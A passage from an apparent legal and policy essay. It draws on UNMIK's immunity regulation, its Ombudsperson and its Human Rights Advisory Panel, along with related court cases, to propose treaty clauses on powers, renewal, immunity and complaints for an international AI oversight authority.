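Resolution 2803 provides for little accountability. The Council asked the Board for a written report every six months and can let the authorisation lapse if the reports do not satisfy it. It did not create a court, an ombudsman or any other body to which people in Gaza could complain. In Bovens's terms, the Board has a forum in New York, as UNMIK did, but none among the people it affects.

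| Body | What happens if the Council does nothing | What a single veto can do |
|---|---|---|
| UNTAET, East Timor | The mission ends | End it, by blocking renewal |
| UNMIK, Kosovo | The mission continues | Keep it alive, by blocking closure |
| Board of Peace, Gaza | The authorisation ends on 31 December 2027 | End the authorisation, by blocking renewal |

About thirteen months of that authorisation remain in December 2026. Its expiry would not necessarily end the Board. Under the charter that Trump and other leaders signed at Davos in January 2026, the Board dissolves at the end of every odd-numbered year unless its chairman renews it. The charter does not mention Gaza, so the chairman alone could keep the Board operating elsewhere after its UN authority there expires.

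### Listed or general powers

An AI treaty could give the authority a closed list of powers or a general power to do whatever its purpose requires. With a closed list, a company or government can check whether the treaty permits a given order. With a general power, the authority itself decides what its purpose requires, unless a court can overrule it.

The case for open-ended powers is that AI changes faster than treaties, so any list of powers drafted today will probably leave out something important. Suppose governments gave the authority powers only over very large training runs. Better algorithms or training spread across many sites could make such runs unnecessary, as Belfield concedes. The authority would then be inspecting the wrong sites, and amending the treaty could require approval from dozens of parliaments.

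In Kosovo, Kouchner could change any law with one signature, yet his unworkable rule stood for twenty weeks because he had consulted too little before choosing the law and then left the text alone after conceding the point. A council of Kosovar and international lawyers to advise on legislation first met on 18 August, more than three weeks after he had signed the rule. Still, correcting it took only a signature, and a treaty amendment would have been much slower.

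A workable compromise would limit the authority to a fixed list of powers in the treaty and put the technical detail in an annex that members can change quickly. The treaty would name functions, such as testing models or inspecting data centres, without tying them to today's methods. The annex would describe the tests and the systems they cover. The authority could also have a temporary emergency power for unforeseen problems, but any measure taken under it would lapse after, say, 90 days unless the member states confirmed it. This would still be slower than a general power if the members were deadlocked, but the authority could act on the first day, and its members would have to take responsibility for any measure that stayed in force.

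The treaty should also settle which existing rules apply when the authority opens, since members will have AI laws and companies will have training runs under way. In 2000, a UN panel on peace operations proposed that future missions bring a ready-made interim criminal code. Stahn objects that a standard code often suits a society badly. This objection has less force for AI testing, because companies in different countries use similar methods, but more for penalties, because national legal traditions treat them very differently.

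### Who may move a capability threshold

An authority that can lower a capability threshold can extend its own reach. Raising the threshold frees some developers from oversight, so large companies have a reason to lobby for it. The drafters therefore need to keep the authority from expanding its reach too easily or yielding too easily to lobbying.

The authority's technical staff would best understand what a test score means, and they could act within days. Member states would be slower, but they answer to parliaments and courts at home. The UN aviation agency takes a middle course. Its council adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of member states register disapproval within a set period, normally three months. An AI treaty could copy this for changes in either direction, and require the staff to publish their reasons with any sensitive test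 details removed.

That procedure counts silence as consent, and many governments have few experts who could review a proposal on frontier AI within three months. A stricter version would require a vote in favour before a threshold is lowered, because a lower threshold extends the authority's power to people it did not cover before. Staff could still lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, for a limited period. To raise one, they should have to present test results from evaluators who are not paid by the affected companies.

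Companies also need to know which threshold applies to a training run that began before the threshold changed. Under Regulation 1999/24, defendants in Kosovo received the most favourable law in force since March 1989. Similarly, a developer facing a penalty could receive the most favourable threshold in force since its run began. The authority could still order new safety measures for the future, but it could not punish conduct that was lawful at the time.

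### Expiry and renewal by vote

An end date forces governments to review the authority they created. Before each renewal they can demand changes, such as a stronger complaints body, and the authority has a reason to cooperate. A permanent mandate sets no date for such a review, and officials rarely propose abolishing their own organisation.

An end date also has risks. Chesterman cites *No exit without strategy*, an April 2001 report in which the Secretary-General warned that the UN had too often withdrawn early and seen violence return. An AI authority might expire just as models became more dangerous. Companies might delay compliance in the hope of outlasting it, and good inspectors might not want a job with an uncertain future.

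If renewing the mandate required every member's consent, any member could threaten to close the authority unless it received favours. If closing it required every member's consent, one satisfied member could keep it open indefinitely, as with UNMIK. Renewal by a two-thirds vote of all members, with no veto, would avoid both problems. Powerful states may refuse to join a body they cannot block, but they could keep a right to leave instead of a veto. The authority's head should have no vote on renewal, whereas the Board of Peace's charter leaves that decision to its chairman.

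The powers need not all expire together. Published standards do little harm if they outlive the body that wrote them, but powers to inspect, license or halt a training run affect people directly and should have a term of perhaps five years. Duties of secrecy should continue after the authority closes, because inspectors may have seen how companies protect their model weights. The treaty should also state who then destroys the authority's confidential files.

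### Separating rule-making from enforcement

In Kosovo the official who made the rules could also explain them to the judges and dismiss the judges. An AI authority could divide these powers among separate bodies. An assembly of member states would adopt the standards, an inspectorate would establish the facts, and an independent panel would decide whether a company or state had broken a rule and what the consequences should be. The inspectors would then be less tempted to stretch a standard to fit a case, and the panel could find that the authority had exceeded its mandate.

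Few people can evaluate frontier AI well, and dividing them among three bodies could leave each one short of skilled staff. The people who test models are also the first to learn where a standard fails. Dividing responsibilities also caused problems in Kosovo, where UNMIK split the rebuilding of the justice system between its UN and OSCE branches. Abrahams describes rivalry and overlapping duties between them, and Human Rights First's interviewees complained that they could not tell who was responsible when something went wrong.

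These objections are better reasons to share staff than to merge the decisions. Inspectors could advise the assembly on a new standard without voting on it, and the panel could borrow an expert who had no part in the disputed inspection. A single named body should still make each decision, because a company ordered to stop a training run needs to know at once who issued the order and who can lift it.

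## Drafting the immunity clause

The immunity clause determines whether a company that loses a dispute inside an AI authority, or a person harmed by one of the authority's mistakes, can take the case to an ordinary court. Immunity stops courts from hearing cases against an organisation or its staff, and almost every international organisation has some form of it. The obvious model for drafters is the UN's own wording, which the UN also relied on when it governed Kosovo.

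### Why international organisations have immunity

An international organisation has no territory of its own, so its offices, bank accounts and staff are always in some country whose government could freeze the accounts, arrest an official or encourage a friendly court to declare a decision void. This would give the host state more influence than the other members. Even honest courts could cause trouble if judges in many countries gave conflicting rulings on the same decision. Hampson (2005), in *The accountability of international personnel taking part in peace support operations*, a paper for a UN human rights body, accepts that officials need some immunity to work independently, but says this is not supposed to be "a vehicle for impunity".

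The UN Charter gives the organisation only the immunities "necessary for the fulfilment of its purposes". Section 2 of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946) goes further, granting immunity from "every form of legal process" unless the UN expressly waives it in a particular case. Even after a waiver, nobody may seize UN property to enforce a judgment. A judge applying section 2 does not have to ask whether immunity is necessary in the case at hand. American courts have read the section as granting absolute immunity "without exception", according to the law firm Debevoise's *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025).

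The Convention protects individuals less fully than the UN itself. Most officials have immunity only for what they say, write and do in their official capacity, which lawyers call functional immunity. The Secretary-General and a small group of senior officials have the full immunity of diplomats. Experts on mission, such as specialists on loan from governments, have functional immunity, and nobody may arrest them or seize their papers. AI inspectors on loan from national testing institutes would probably have this status if the authority were part of the UN.

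These protections exist in the UN's interests, not for their holders' personal benefit. Section 20 therefore gives the Secretary-General both the right and the duty to waive an official's immunity where, "in his opinion", it would impede the course of justice and he can waive it without harming the UN's interests. But he decides whether the duty has arisen, and he heads the organisation whose interests he has to weigh. The International Court of Justice strengthened his position in 1999, when companies were suing a UN expert for defamation in Malaysia. It advised that national courts should presume the Secretary-General's finding that an expert acted officially is correct, and may disregard it only for the most compelling reasons.

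In return for immunity, section 29 of the Convention requires the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for contract disputes and other disputes "of a private law character", and for disputes involving officials whose immunity the Secretary-General has not waived. An unpaid bill or a traffic accident is a private-law matter, but a refused permit is not, because only a public authority can refuse one. Under section 30, a dispute about the Convention between the UN and a member state goes to the International Court of Justice for an opinion that both must accept, so a claimant whom the UN ignores cannot enforce the duty unless a government takes up the case.

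### How UNMIK wrote its own immunity

Peacekeeping missions normally agree their immunities with the host government. UNMIK had no such agreement with Yugoslavia and set its own immunities in *Regulation No. 2000/47*, which Kouchner signed on 18 August 2000.

Section 1 defines the beneficiaries, who include the NATO-led force and everyone with an UNMIK identity card who is assigned to the civil mission's UN, OSCE or European Union branch.

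Section 2 gives the force immunity from any legal process. Its foreign personnel are immune from Kosovo's courts for any act, and only their home states may arrest or try them. Local employees are immune only for their work for the force. Both groups must respect local law except where it conflicts with the force's mandate.

Section 3 gives UNMIK the same institutional immunity. The Special Representative, his five deputies and the police commissioner are immune from local courts for any civil or criminal act, and the Special Representative may add other high-ranking officials. The rest of the staff, including local recruits, are immune only for their official acts, but nobody in Kosovo may arrest them for any reason. They must respect local law, and the soldiers' exception to that duty does not apply to them.

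Section 4 exempts contractors from local law on the terms of their contracts, and foreign contractors from local licensing rules. It gives the force's contractors, but not UNMIK's, immunity for work under their contracts. Under section 5, these immunities continue after a person leaves the job and after the mission ends.

Section 6 repeats the Convention's waiver formula for UNMIK staff, but requires the Secretary-General to consult the heads of the OSCE and EU branches about their own staff. Requests to waive a soldier's immunity go to the commander of that soldier's national contingent. The section covers only individuals and contractors, so it provides no way to request a waiver of UNMIK's own immunity. The UN could still waive that immunity under the 1946 Convention, which section 9 leaves in force.

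Section 7 sends claims for death, injury and property damage to claims commissions, which UNMIK and the force would set up themselves "in the manner to be provided for". It excludes damage from "operational necessity" and sets no deadline. Section 8 commits UNMIK to look for free premises for the force. Section 10 makes the regulation override any inconsistent law, and section 11 backdates it to 10 June 1999.

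Kouchner wrote an immunity for himself, kept the power to extend it to colleagues and made it retroactive by fourteen months. It probably changed little for him, since Special Representatives usually hold a rank that already carries diplomatic immunity. But the 1946 Convention does not give that protection to a police commissioner.

### A government protected against itself

Kosovo's first Ombudsperson, Marek Antoni Nowicki, objected to UNMIK's immunity regulation in his first special report in April 2001. He argued that organisations need immunity to protect them from the government of the country where they work, but in Kosovo UNMIK was the government, and there was "no need for a government to be protected against itself". He added that democracies that respect the rule of law do not exempt themselves from every kind of legal responsibility. The OSCE's monitors also concluded that the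 regulation was incompatible with human rights standards.

Hampson makes the same point more bluntly: "Governments do not have immunity." This is a little too strong, because many states limit the damages citizens can claim from them. But Everly notes in *Reviewing Governmental Acts of the United Nations in Kosovo* (2007) that even in countries with a strong tradition of state immunity, courts can often strike down a rule that conflicts with higher law. UNMIK's lawyers rejected this kind of review as well.

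In one case, Elife Murseli went to a municipal court to challenge a decision by her municipality and UNMIK's education department. UNMIK claimed immunity, but the court found that it did not apply and ruled in her favour. UNMIK then refused to carry out the judgment, again citing immunity. In December 2001 the Ombudsperson found that this violated her right to a fair hearing under the European Convention on Human Rights, but he could not make UNMIK comply.

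Immunity also covered soldiers and police. Human Rights Watch's *Better Late Than Never* (2007) explains that only their home countries could act against them, usually after they had left, so complainants could rarely learn the result. Marshall, in the *Harvard Human Rights Journal*, concludes that the immunities left people in Kosovo without an effective remedy for human rights violations.

### The UN's defence

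UNMIK's immunities resembled those of other peacekeeping missions, and its supporters feared that opponents would use the courts to derail the peace process. The fear had some basis, since OSCE monitors found examples of people threatening judges or prosecutors in all five of Kosovo's district courts, and a judge threatened by former guerrillas could not easily review an order against them. This was a good reason to keep such cases out of the local courts in 2000, but not to have no court at all, because UNMIK was already appointing international judges who could have heard them. In 2001 UNMIK created a commission to review detentions ordered by the Special Representative. This was the closest it came to providing such a court, and the commission heard one case.

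The UN also argues that it offers other remedies. In *Procedures in place for implementation of article VIII, section 29* (1995), the Secretary-General told the General Assembly how the UN was meeting its duty to settle claims. Its commercial contracts provide for binding arbitration, and the UN agrees to arbitrate even when a contract omits the clause. Insurers handle most road accident claims. Peacekeeping missions have internal boards that recommend compensation for injuries and damage. The UN's model agreement with host states provides for a more independent commission, with one member chosen by the UN, one by the host government and a chairman chosen jointly, but by 1995 no mission had set one up.

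The same United Nations report rules out litigation or arbitration over "political or policy-related grievances", because the Secretary-General considers it a poor use of public money. This is sensible for an organisation that holds conferences and sends observers, since it prevents people from claiming damages over a Security Council vote. In Kosovo it would have excluded claims about most of what a government does. Closing a newspaper, cancelling a tender or detaining a suspect is a policy decision, and the person affected has no private-law claim.

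According to the 1995 report, the Secretary-General had waived immunity in the great majority of reported cases, but most of these were traffic accidents and family disputes, in which the UN has little at stake. Everly reports that by 2007 nobody had waived the Special Representative's immunity for any of his governmental acts. Decisions about staff were erratic. Hampson describes a rape case against a Jordanian police officer in which the Special Representative first waived immunity and later announced that it had never applied. In a Kosovo murder case, the UN waived the suspect's immunity, although murder can hardly be an official act and so should not need a waiver.

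UNMIK's legal office once proposed a compromise in which immunity would cover the mission when it acted as a peacekeeper but not when it acted as a government. The OSCE mission objected that officials could not easily tell which role they had been in when they made a given decision. By then, the Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina had found a workable version of this distinction. In November 2000 it held that when the High Representative imposes a law in place of the national parliament, he acts as a national authority, so the court may review that law like any other. The court then upheld the law, which created a state border service, and its review did not stop him from governing.

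A few judges in Kosovo tried something similar. In the 2004 Termosistem case, a panel of three international and two local judges had to apply an UNMIK regulation on sharing privatisation proceeds with workers. The regulation required written evidence from workers who claimed that discrimination had cost them their share. The panel found this requirement inconsistent with human rights standards, accepted other evidence and added a group of Kosovo Serbs to the list of eligible workers. Privatisation continued, and a new law soon allowed other kinds of proof, although an UNMIK lawyer told Everly that this did not mean the mission accepted judicial review.

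Other judges were less successful. The Supreme Court overruled an international judge who had refused to enforce a fine against the newspaper Bota Sot. In 2005 a municipal court ordered that a mobile-phone contract be carried out, although the Special Representative had cancelled the tender as flawed. UNMIK's spokesperson declared the decision unenforceable, and nobody carried out the contract. The court had given almost no reasons, so UNMIK may well have been right about the tender. But no higher court ruled on the point, so UNMIK in effect decided its own case.

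### What courts have made of immunity

The most useful test for a drafter is whether people who cannot sue an organisation have "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights. The European Court of Human Rights treated this as an important factor in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy were British programmers who worked at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt, Germany, but outside firms employed them. When the agency stopped using them, they sued it in the German labour courts, arguing that German law had made them its employees. The courts dismissed the case because of the agency's immunity. The European Court agreed that immunity protects organisations from interference by individual governments, but said that states cannot escape their human rights duties by giving tasks to an organisation and then making it immune. It found that Germany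 had not violated the men's right of access to a court, because they could have gone to the agency's own appeals board or claimed damages from the firms that had hired them.

The test proved weaker when the UN was the defendant. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, a UN "safe area" guarded by Dutch peacekeepers, and killed more than 7,000 Bosniak men and boys. The Mothers of Srebrenica, an association of relatives, sued the UN and the Netherlands in the Dutch courts. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the UN's immunity was absolute and that the Waite and Kennedy test did not apply to it. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the relatives' complaint in 2013. It reasoned that if national courts could judge military operations authorised by the Security Council under Chapter VII, individual states could interfere with the UN's central task. The court held that even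 an allegation of failing to prevent genocide did not lift the immunity. It accepted that the relatives had no other way to bring the UN before a tribunal, but held that this did not by itself make the immunity a violation.

European courts would probably apply the alternative-remedy test to an AI authority created by treaty, because it would look more like the European Space Agency than a Chapter VII force. They might not apply it if the Security Council created the authority. Drafters who want immunity to depend on an alternative remedy should therefore write that condition into the treaty instead of expecting judges to supply it.

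American law took a different route in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). The corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen sued it in Washington over pollution. A 1945 statute gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments, which was then almost complete. Later law allows suits against foreign governments over their commercial activities. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to one, that organisations' immunity had shrunk along with that of governments. Chief Justice John Roberts responded to concerns about a flood of lawsuits by noting that an organisation's founding treaty can provide for more immunity. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the ruling would hamper the work Congress had wanted to protect. The farmers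 and fishermen still lost, because lower courts later found that the conduct central to their claim had taken place in India.

*Balancing Jurisdictional immunity and responsibility of international organisations* (Mathur and Agarwal, 2025) describes the immunity of international organisations as absolute. Since Jam, that has not been true in the United States for organisations that rely only on the 1945 statute. But the exception for commercial activity would do little for a company that an AI authority had refused a licence. In a 1992 case about Argentine bonds, the Supreme Court explained that a government acts commercially when it buys army boots, but not when it regulates foreign exchange, because no private business can do that. Licensing a training run is also regulation, so a clause modelled on Jam would let a caterer sue the authority over an unpaid bill but not let a developer sue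 over a ban on its model.

The latest major ruling concerned UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. AP's *Judge dismisses lawsuit claiming UN agency enabled Hamas' deadly attack on Israel* (2025) reports that families of people killed in Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 sued the agency and seven current and former senior officials in New York, alleging that it had provided more than $1 billion that enabled the attack. The Biden administration told the court that UNRWA was immune. In April 2025 the Trump administration reversed this position and said the defendants "must answer these allegations in American courts", according to Al-Monitor's *US judge dismisses lawsuit accusing UN agency aiding Hamas attack Israel* (2025). It argued that UNRWA was a specialised agency, which the 1946 Convention does not cover, rather than a subsidiary organ of the UN.

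Judge Analisa Torres dismissed the UNRWA case in 2025. She found the Convention's text unambiguous and gave little weight to either administration's view. She also refused to make an exception for the gravest violations of international law. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration's Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case* criticises part of her reasoning on the burden of proof but defends the result as plainly correct. Clear wording protected the agency even after the US government had reversed its position. An AI treaty should therefore name every body that its immunity covers, including regional offices and testing laboratories, so that later governments cannot easily dispute their status.

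### Four possible clauses for an AI authority

Two hypothetical cases show how the possible clauses differ. In the first, the authority orders a large developer to pause a training run. The developer asks a court in its home country to suspend the order and make the authority hand over its test files, while the developer's investors sue for billions in three other countries. In the second, inspectors confuse a small company's test results with another firm's, and the authority withdraws the small company's licence. By the time the authority admits the mistake, the company is bankrupt.

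| Clause | Developer trying to block the order | Small company with a good claim |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute immunity | Courts dismiss the suits | Court dismisses the claim too |
| Immunity for official functions only | Courts dismiss the suits, since the order is official | Court dismisses it, unless someone acted privately |
| Immunity that lapses where no other remedy exists | Developer must use the authority's tribunal, if it has a good one | Tribunal hears the claim, or a court does |
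| Waiver by an independent panel | Panel refuses | Panel can let the claim go to court |

**Absolute immunity** gives the authority the best protection against pressure. US courts have upheld it even against claims by the families of Haitians who died of cholera that UN peacekeepers had brought to the country. A promise to set up a fair claims process may not be enough to protect victims. Section 29 of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations has required the UN to provide one since 1946, yet the relatives of those killed at Srebrenica never got one, and no court could make the UN provide it.

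**Immunity for official functions** works well for individuals. An inspector who sells a company's model weights is not performing an official function, so police could arrest the inspector and the company could sue. This limit changes little for the authority itself, because everything it does through its staff can be described as official. The small company would still lose, just as it would under absolute immunity. Someone must also decide what counts as official, and in the UN's missions that was the Special Representative.

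Claimants can also be left with no one to sue in local courts. In East Timor, a Japanese national sued the Special Representative personally, along with the justice minister, the prosecutor-general and a judge, for wrongful arrest and unlawful detention. The district court awarded compensation, but according to Hampson, the appeal court overturned the award because the complaint should have been against the UN, which is immune in local courts. The claimant eventually received compensation out of court, which depended on the UN's goodwill.

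**Immunity that lapses** turns the Waite and Kennedy test into a treaty rule. The authority keeps its immunity as long as it offers an independent tribunal that can give binding decisions, and loses it for any claim the tribunal cannot hear. This gives the authority a strong reason to set up a good tribunal and fund it properly. But the developer's lawyers would argue in every country that the tribunal was inadequate, and courts might disagree with each other. The treaty could prevent this by listing the conditions for an adequate tribunal and letting one court, perhaps in the authority's host country, decide for all members whether the tribunal meets them.

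**Waiver by an independent panel** removes the conflict of interest in section 20, since the head of the organisation would no longer judge whether a lawsuit harmed its interests. The panel could turn away the developer within days and let the bankrupt company proceed. Because the outcome would depend on who sat on the panel, members should serve a single term and never have worked for the authority or a company it regulates. They should have to publish their reasons and decide within a fixed time, such as 60 days. The clause should drop the Convention's general exception for the interests of the organisation and let the panel refuse a waiver only on narrow grounds, for example that the trial would reveal how a model helps someone build a weapon. If the panel refuses, it should send the claimant to a tribunal whose members can see secret material.

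The last two clauses suit different defendants, so a treaty could use both. The authority itself would have immunity that lapses where its tribunal offers no remedy. Its staff would have functional immunity, and the panel would decide whether an act was official and whether to waive immunity. This would avoid the problem that the OSCE saw in Kosovo, because licences, certificates, inspections and halt orders are documented formal acts, so it would be clear whether an official was acting as a regulator.

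Even where immunity lapses, a national court should be able to award money but not suspend a safety order, because a mistaken suspension could let a dangerous training run continue. Only the tribunal should have the power to suspend such orders, and it should be able to act within days, or a wrongly halted company could fail while waiting. The authority's files should remain protected in every case, since they would contain the secrets of all the companies it inspects. The ban on seizing property could stay, provided the treaty obliges the authority to pay final judgments from its budget. Without that duty, a successful claimant could be left, like Elife Murseli, with a judgment that the losing party declined to carry out.

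These clauses would bind only the states that joined. If the United States stayed out, American companies could sue the authority at home. The 1945 statute would not normally protect it, because that law covers organisations in which the United States takes part, though American judges might still dismiss a case that had no connection with the country. The authority would be safer if it kept its bank accounts, staff and test files in member states, but that would keep its inspectors away from many of the companies that matter most.

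## Setting up a body that hears complaints

An organisation that keeps ordinary courts out of its affairs has to give people another place to complain. UNMIK set up the Ombudsperson Institution, which opened in 2000, and then the Human Rights Advisory Panel, which first sat in November 2007. Neither could bind the mission. The Panel upheld nearly every complaint that it examined in full, but UNMIK paid none of the compensation that it recommended.

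The fullest account of both bodies is the Human Rights Advisory Panel's final report (2016), published as the panel closed. The panel's members were parties to the dispute, and one of them, Marek Nowicki, had also been the Ombudsperson. But the report reprints the regulations in full and quotes UNMIK's internal letters, so readers can check much of its account.

### An Ombudsperson who could only advise

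The Rambouillet Accords, the peace plan that Yugoslavia refused to sign before the NATO bombing, provided for an ombudsperson in Kosovo before the UN mission existed. The Secretary-General told the Security Council in July 1999 that Kosovo would have one. UNMIK created the office through Regulation 2000/38 on 30 June 2000, and Nowicki, a Polish human rights lawyer, started work the next month. He could investigate complaints that international or local authorities had violated human rights or abused their power. He could also inspect places of detention, visit prisoners and advise whether a law met international standards, but he had no power to issue orders.

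The office received about 1,400 complaints against UNMIK over the following years. According to the Human Rights Advisory Panel, the mission often refused to cooperate and failed to carry out Nowicki's recommendations. In March 2004 Nowicki explained the flaw to a committee of European parliamentarians. He had to report each violation to the Special Representative, who supervised the body that had committed it. When the Special Representative ran the matter directly, he received the report on his own conduct. No parliament could press UNMIK to act on Nowicki's findings.

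In February 2006 a new regulation turned the Ombudsperson into a Kosovo institution and ended its jurisdiction over UNMIK. Five weeks later UNMIK founded the Advisory Panel, which first met twenty months after that. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Norwegian Helsinki Committee objected in 2008 that for almost two years neither body had been able to deal with complaints against the mission.

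### Why UNMIK chose the weakest of three options

The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, pressed for something stronger. In May 2004 a committee of its parliamentary assembly asked the Venice Commission, which advises the Council on constitutional law, whether UNMIK should come under the European Court of Human Rights or a special chamber like the one in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

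The Venice Commission's *Opinion on Human Rights in Kosovo* (2004) recommended a human rights court for Kosovo and, until that existed, a panel of three independent international experts nominated by the President of the European Court of Human Rights. The panel would take cases in which the Ombudsperson had found a violation that UNMIK would not admit. Its opinions would be advisory, but UNMIK would promise in advance to accept them. The Special Representative could depart from an opinion only for extraordinary reasons, which he would have to publish. Complainants could also ask UNMIK for redress, including compensation.

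UNMIK's leaders disagreed about how to respond. The principal deputy to the Special Representative opposed any new form of judicial review. The mission's legal adviser thought this too negative and suggested that the UN would never let an outside body supervise and sanction it, but might accept an advisory panel for the time being. In January 2005 the Special Representative sent UN headquarters three options: the jurisdiction of the European Court, a human rights court for Kosovo with binding powers, or an advisory panel. He recommended the panel, arguing that the other two would conflict with the UN's immunities and might limit its freedom to interpret UNMIK's mandate. UNMIK's critics wanted someone to check that freedom. He also expected a panel to be quick to set up, but it did not meet for almost three years.

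The OSCE objected in February 2005 that a panel without binding powers would largely duplicate the Ombudsperson. It proposed that, if UNMIK insisted on a panel, the panel's decisions should take effect after a set period unless the Special Representative intervened and published his reasons. UNMIK did not adopt the idea.

Over the next year the UN's lawyers weakened the plan further. A first draft let the panel check UNMIK's draft regulations against human rights standards, but by May 2005 the draft no longer included that power. In January 2006 headquarters objected that an advisory body should not be able to demand files or testimony. Under the final text the Panel could only ask for them, and the Special Representative would decide whether to comply, bearing in mind "the interests of UNMIK and the United Nations as a whole".

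Regulation 2006/12, which the Special Representative signed on 23 March 2006, kept some useful parts of the original plan. The President of the European Court still proposed the members, and the Panel had to publish its findings promptly. It could apply eight human rights instruments, a wider set than the European Court uses. But the Special Representative kept "exclusive authority and discretion" over whether to act on a finding, and UNMIK no longer promised to accept the Panel's findings.

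The regulation also covered only violations after 23 April 2005 and older ones that were continuing. UNMIK's lawyers reasoned that evidence about earlier events was no longer reliable enough. The date excluded most of what UNMIK had done in its first six years, when it was most powerful, and its response to the March 2004 riots, which killed 19 people. The Panel had no jurisdiction over the NATO-led force.

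### Twenty months without a sitting

The President of the European Court proposed three members in June 2006, and the Special Representative appointed them in January 2007. UNMIK had left the Panel out of its budget for 2006–07, and its administrators insisted on advertising each staff post in the normal UN way. In June 2007 some officials suggested to UN headquarters that it might be too late to convene the Panel, because they expected the mission to close soon. Headquarters told them in July to convene it without delay.

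Some complaints were rejected because of the wait. A complainant had to apply within six months of the last decision in the matter. In the *Demirović* case that period ran out in May 2007, half a year before the Panel first met, when few people had heard of it. The Panel found no ground for an exception and had to reject the complaint. It suggested that the complainant ask the Special Representative to change the rule, but the Special Representative never changed it.

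The Human Rights Advisory Panel started with one executive officer and one assistant. It borrowed a lawyer from the European Court for two months and another from Finland for about six. Sweden offered to pay for a third, but UNMIK said it could not accept the money, and the lawyer started work more than a year later, through another UN agency. By the time the Panel had three lawyers of its own, in 2010, it had already received most of its 527 complaints. Its *Annual Report 2009* blames UNMIK for never properly assessing what the Panel would need.

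People also had trouble finding the Panel. Its office was inside UNMIK's guarded compound, and the Special Representative refused to move it, although a UN human rights committee had recommended offices elsewhere. UNMIK made a television announcement about the Panel but had no budget to air it. One small Serbian-language channel showed it free a few times, and the Albanian version never aired. Most complainants were Kosovo Serbs. The Panel's members say they can only speculate why so few Albanians complained about missing relatives. One reason may be that the Panel's staff met associations of victims' families and legal aid projects in Serbia shortly before most of the complaints about missing relatives arrived.

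### The hearing in *Balaj and Others*

The conflict between the Panel and UNMIK came into the open over a case about a demonstration in Pristina in February 2007. Romanian police serving under UNMIK fired rubber bullets that killed Mon Balaj and Arben Xheladini and seriously injured two others. The complainants, unlike most, had lawyers, and the Panel planned a public hearing, which its regulation allowed.

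The Panel first chose the district court in Pristina, which had interpreting equipment and was open to the public. The Special Representative refused in December 2008, because people might think "that a court is sitting over UNMIK". The two sides then agreed on an auditorium belonging to EULEX, the European Union mission that had just taken over police and justice from UNMIK. EULEX withdrew the offer days before the hearing in March 2009, because it feared being associated with a sensitive part of UNMIK's past. UNMIK told the Panel that no public hearing was possible anywhere in the city at that time. The Panel heard the parties in private, in its own office container at UNMIK headquarters, and set a public hearing for 4 June.

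The Special Representative replied that UNMIK would not attend. In May he wrote that the complainants' lawyers had misused the private hearing as a forum that "holds court over UNMIK or the UN", and he announced new rules. The Panel cancelled the June hearing.

The regulation let the Special Representative issue directions to implement it, so UNMIK, the defendant in every case, could rewrite the procedure. Lamberto Zannier, then Special Representative, did so in Administrative Direction 2009/1 of 17 October 2009, which also applied to pending cases. Complainants could now do little more at a hearing than summarise what they had already written. The Panel could ask only questions that clarified the facts, and it never held another hearing.

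UNMIK could also raise new objections to a complaint at any stage, and the Panel had to resolve them before continuing. The Panel's members estimate that this may have kept it running two or three years longer, without benefit to anyone. Another clause excluded every complaint that was, or might later become, the subject of a claim in the UN's own compensation process. The Panel therefore had to reject *Balaj*, as well as a complaint from Roma families whom UNMIK had housed on land poisoned by lead. The Panel also could not decide any case while a seat was vacant, so after one member resigned in June, it decided nothing until a successor arrived in February 2010.

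Finally, the direction closed the Panel to new complaints after 31 March 2010. Some limit was reasonable, because UNMIK had handed police and justice to EULEX in December 2008 and could no longer commit most kinds of violation. But it could have kept accepting complaints only about events before the handover. According to IntelliNews' *Human rights panel slams violations by UN mission in Kosovo*, the Panel knew of many more people who wanted to complain.

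Accounts of the consultation over these rules differ. The Secretary-General told the Security Council in June 2009 that Zannier and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights had agreed to reaffirm that hearings were not adversarial. The Panel's members recall that the High Commissioner's office supported them against the new rules. Both accounts may be true, because the rules went well beyond the conduct of hearings.

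The Panel reopened *Balaj* in 2012, over UNMIK's objection, after the UN's compensation process had finished. It reasoned that the deadline would otherwise bar a complaint that had been valid when filed. In February 2015, eight years after the shooting, it found that the police had used more force than was absolutely necessary and that the investigation had been neither independent nor thorough enough.

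### What UNMIK did with the findings

The Panel closed all 527 cases and counts 335 opinions in which it found violations. The largest group concerned missing and murdered people, mostly Serbs, whose relatives complained that UNMIK had not properly investigated. The Panel found a violation of the right to life in 233 of the 248 such cases it admitted. It also sped up. It had completed only 92 cases by the end of March 2011, but IntelliNews reports that it considered 88 between January 2015 and May 2016 and found violations in 83.

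UNMIK lost almost every time independent lawyers examined its conduct in full. These rates do not measure how often it violated human rights in general, because the Panel had already removed weak complaints and many of the rest raised the same issue.

The Panel's claim that UNMIK followed none of its recommendations is slightly too harsh, because in some cases the mission did part of what the Panel had asked. In property cases the Panel recommended diplomatic efforts to get the courts to proceed, and UNMIK sent EULEX a standard letter each time. UNMIK also asked EULEX to continue the investigations into missing people. EULEX set up a task force in 2013, but told the Panel in 2015 that it would reopen none of the cases and pass them to the Kosovo authorities.

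The Panel also recommended public apologies. The Special Representative sent each family the same letter, expressing deep regret that there had been no effective investigation. The Panel considered that the letters were not public and did not amount to apologies.

UNMIK replied that a 1998 General Assembly resolution allowed it to pay compensation only for material damage or physical harm. The relatives of missing people had suffered mainly mental distress, so the rule blocked most of the awards. The Special Representative raised the problem with the Security Council in 2015 and reported in 2016 that he had made no progress.

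In its last annual report, quoted in Prishtina Insight's *UN panel admits ‘total failure’ at holding Kosovo mission accountable*, the Panel concluded that UNMIK had victimised the complainants twice. The members apologised to them for the Panel's "role in this sham". Jennifer Brush, UNMIK's deputy head in 2014 and 2015, told the same publication that the Panel had been the best the UN could do after 1999, "but it did not work".

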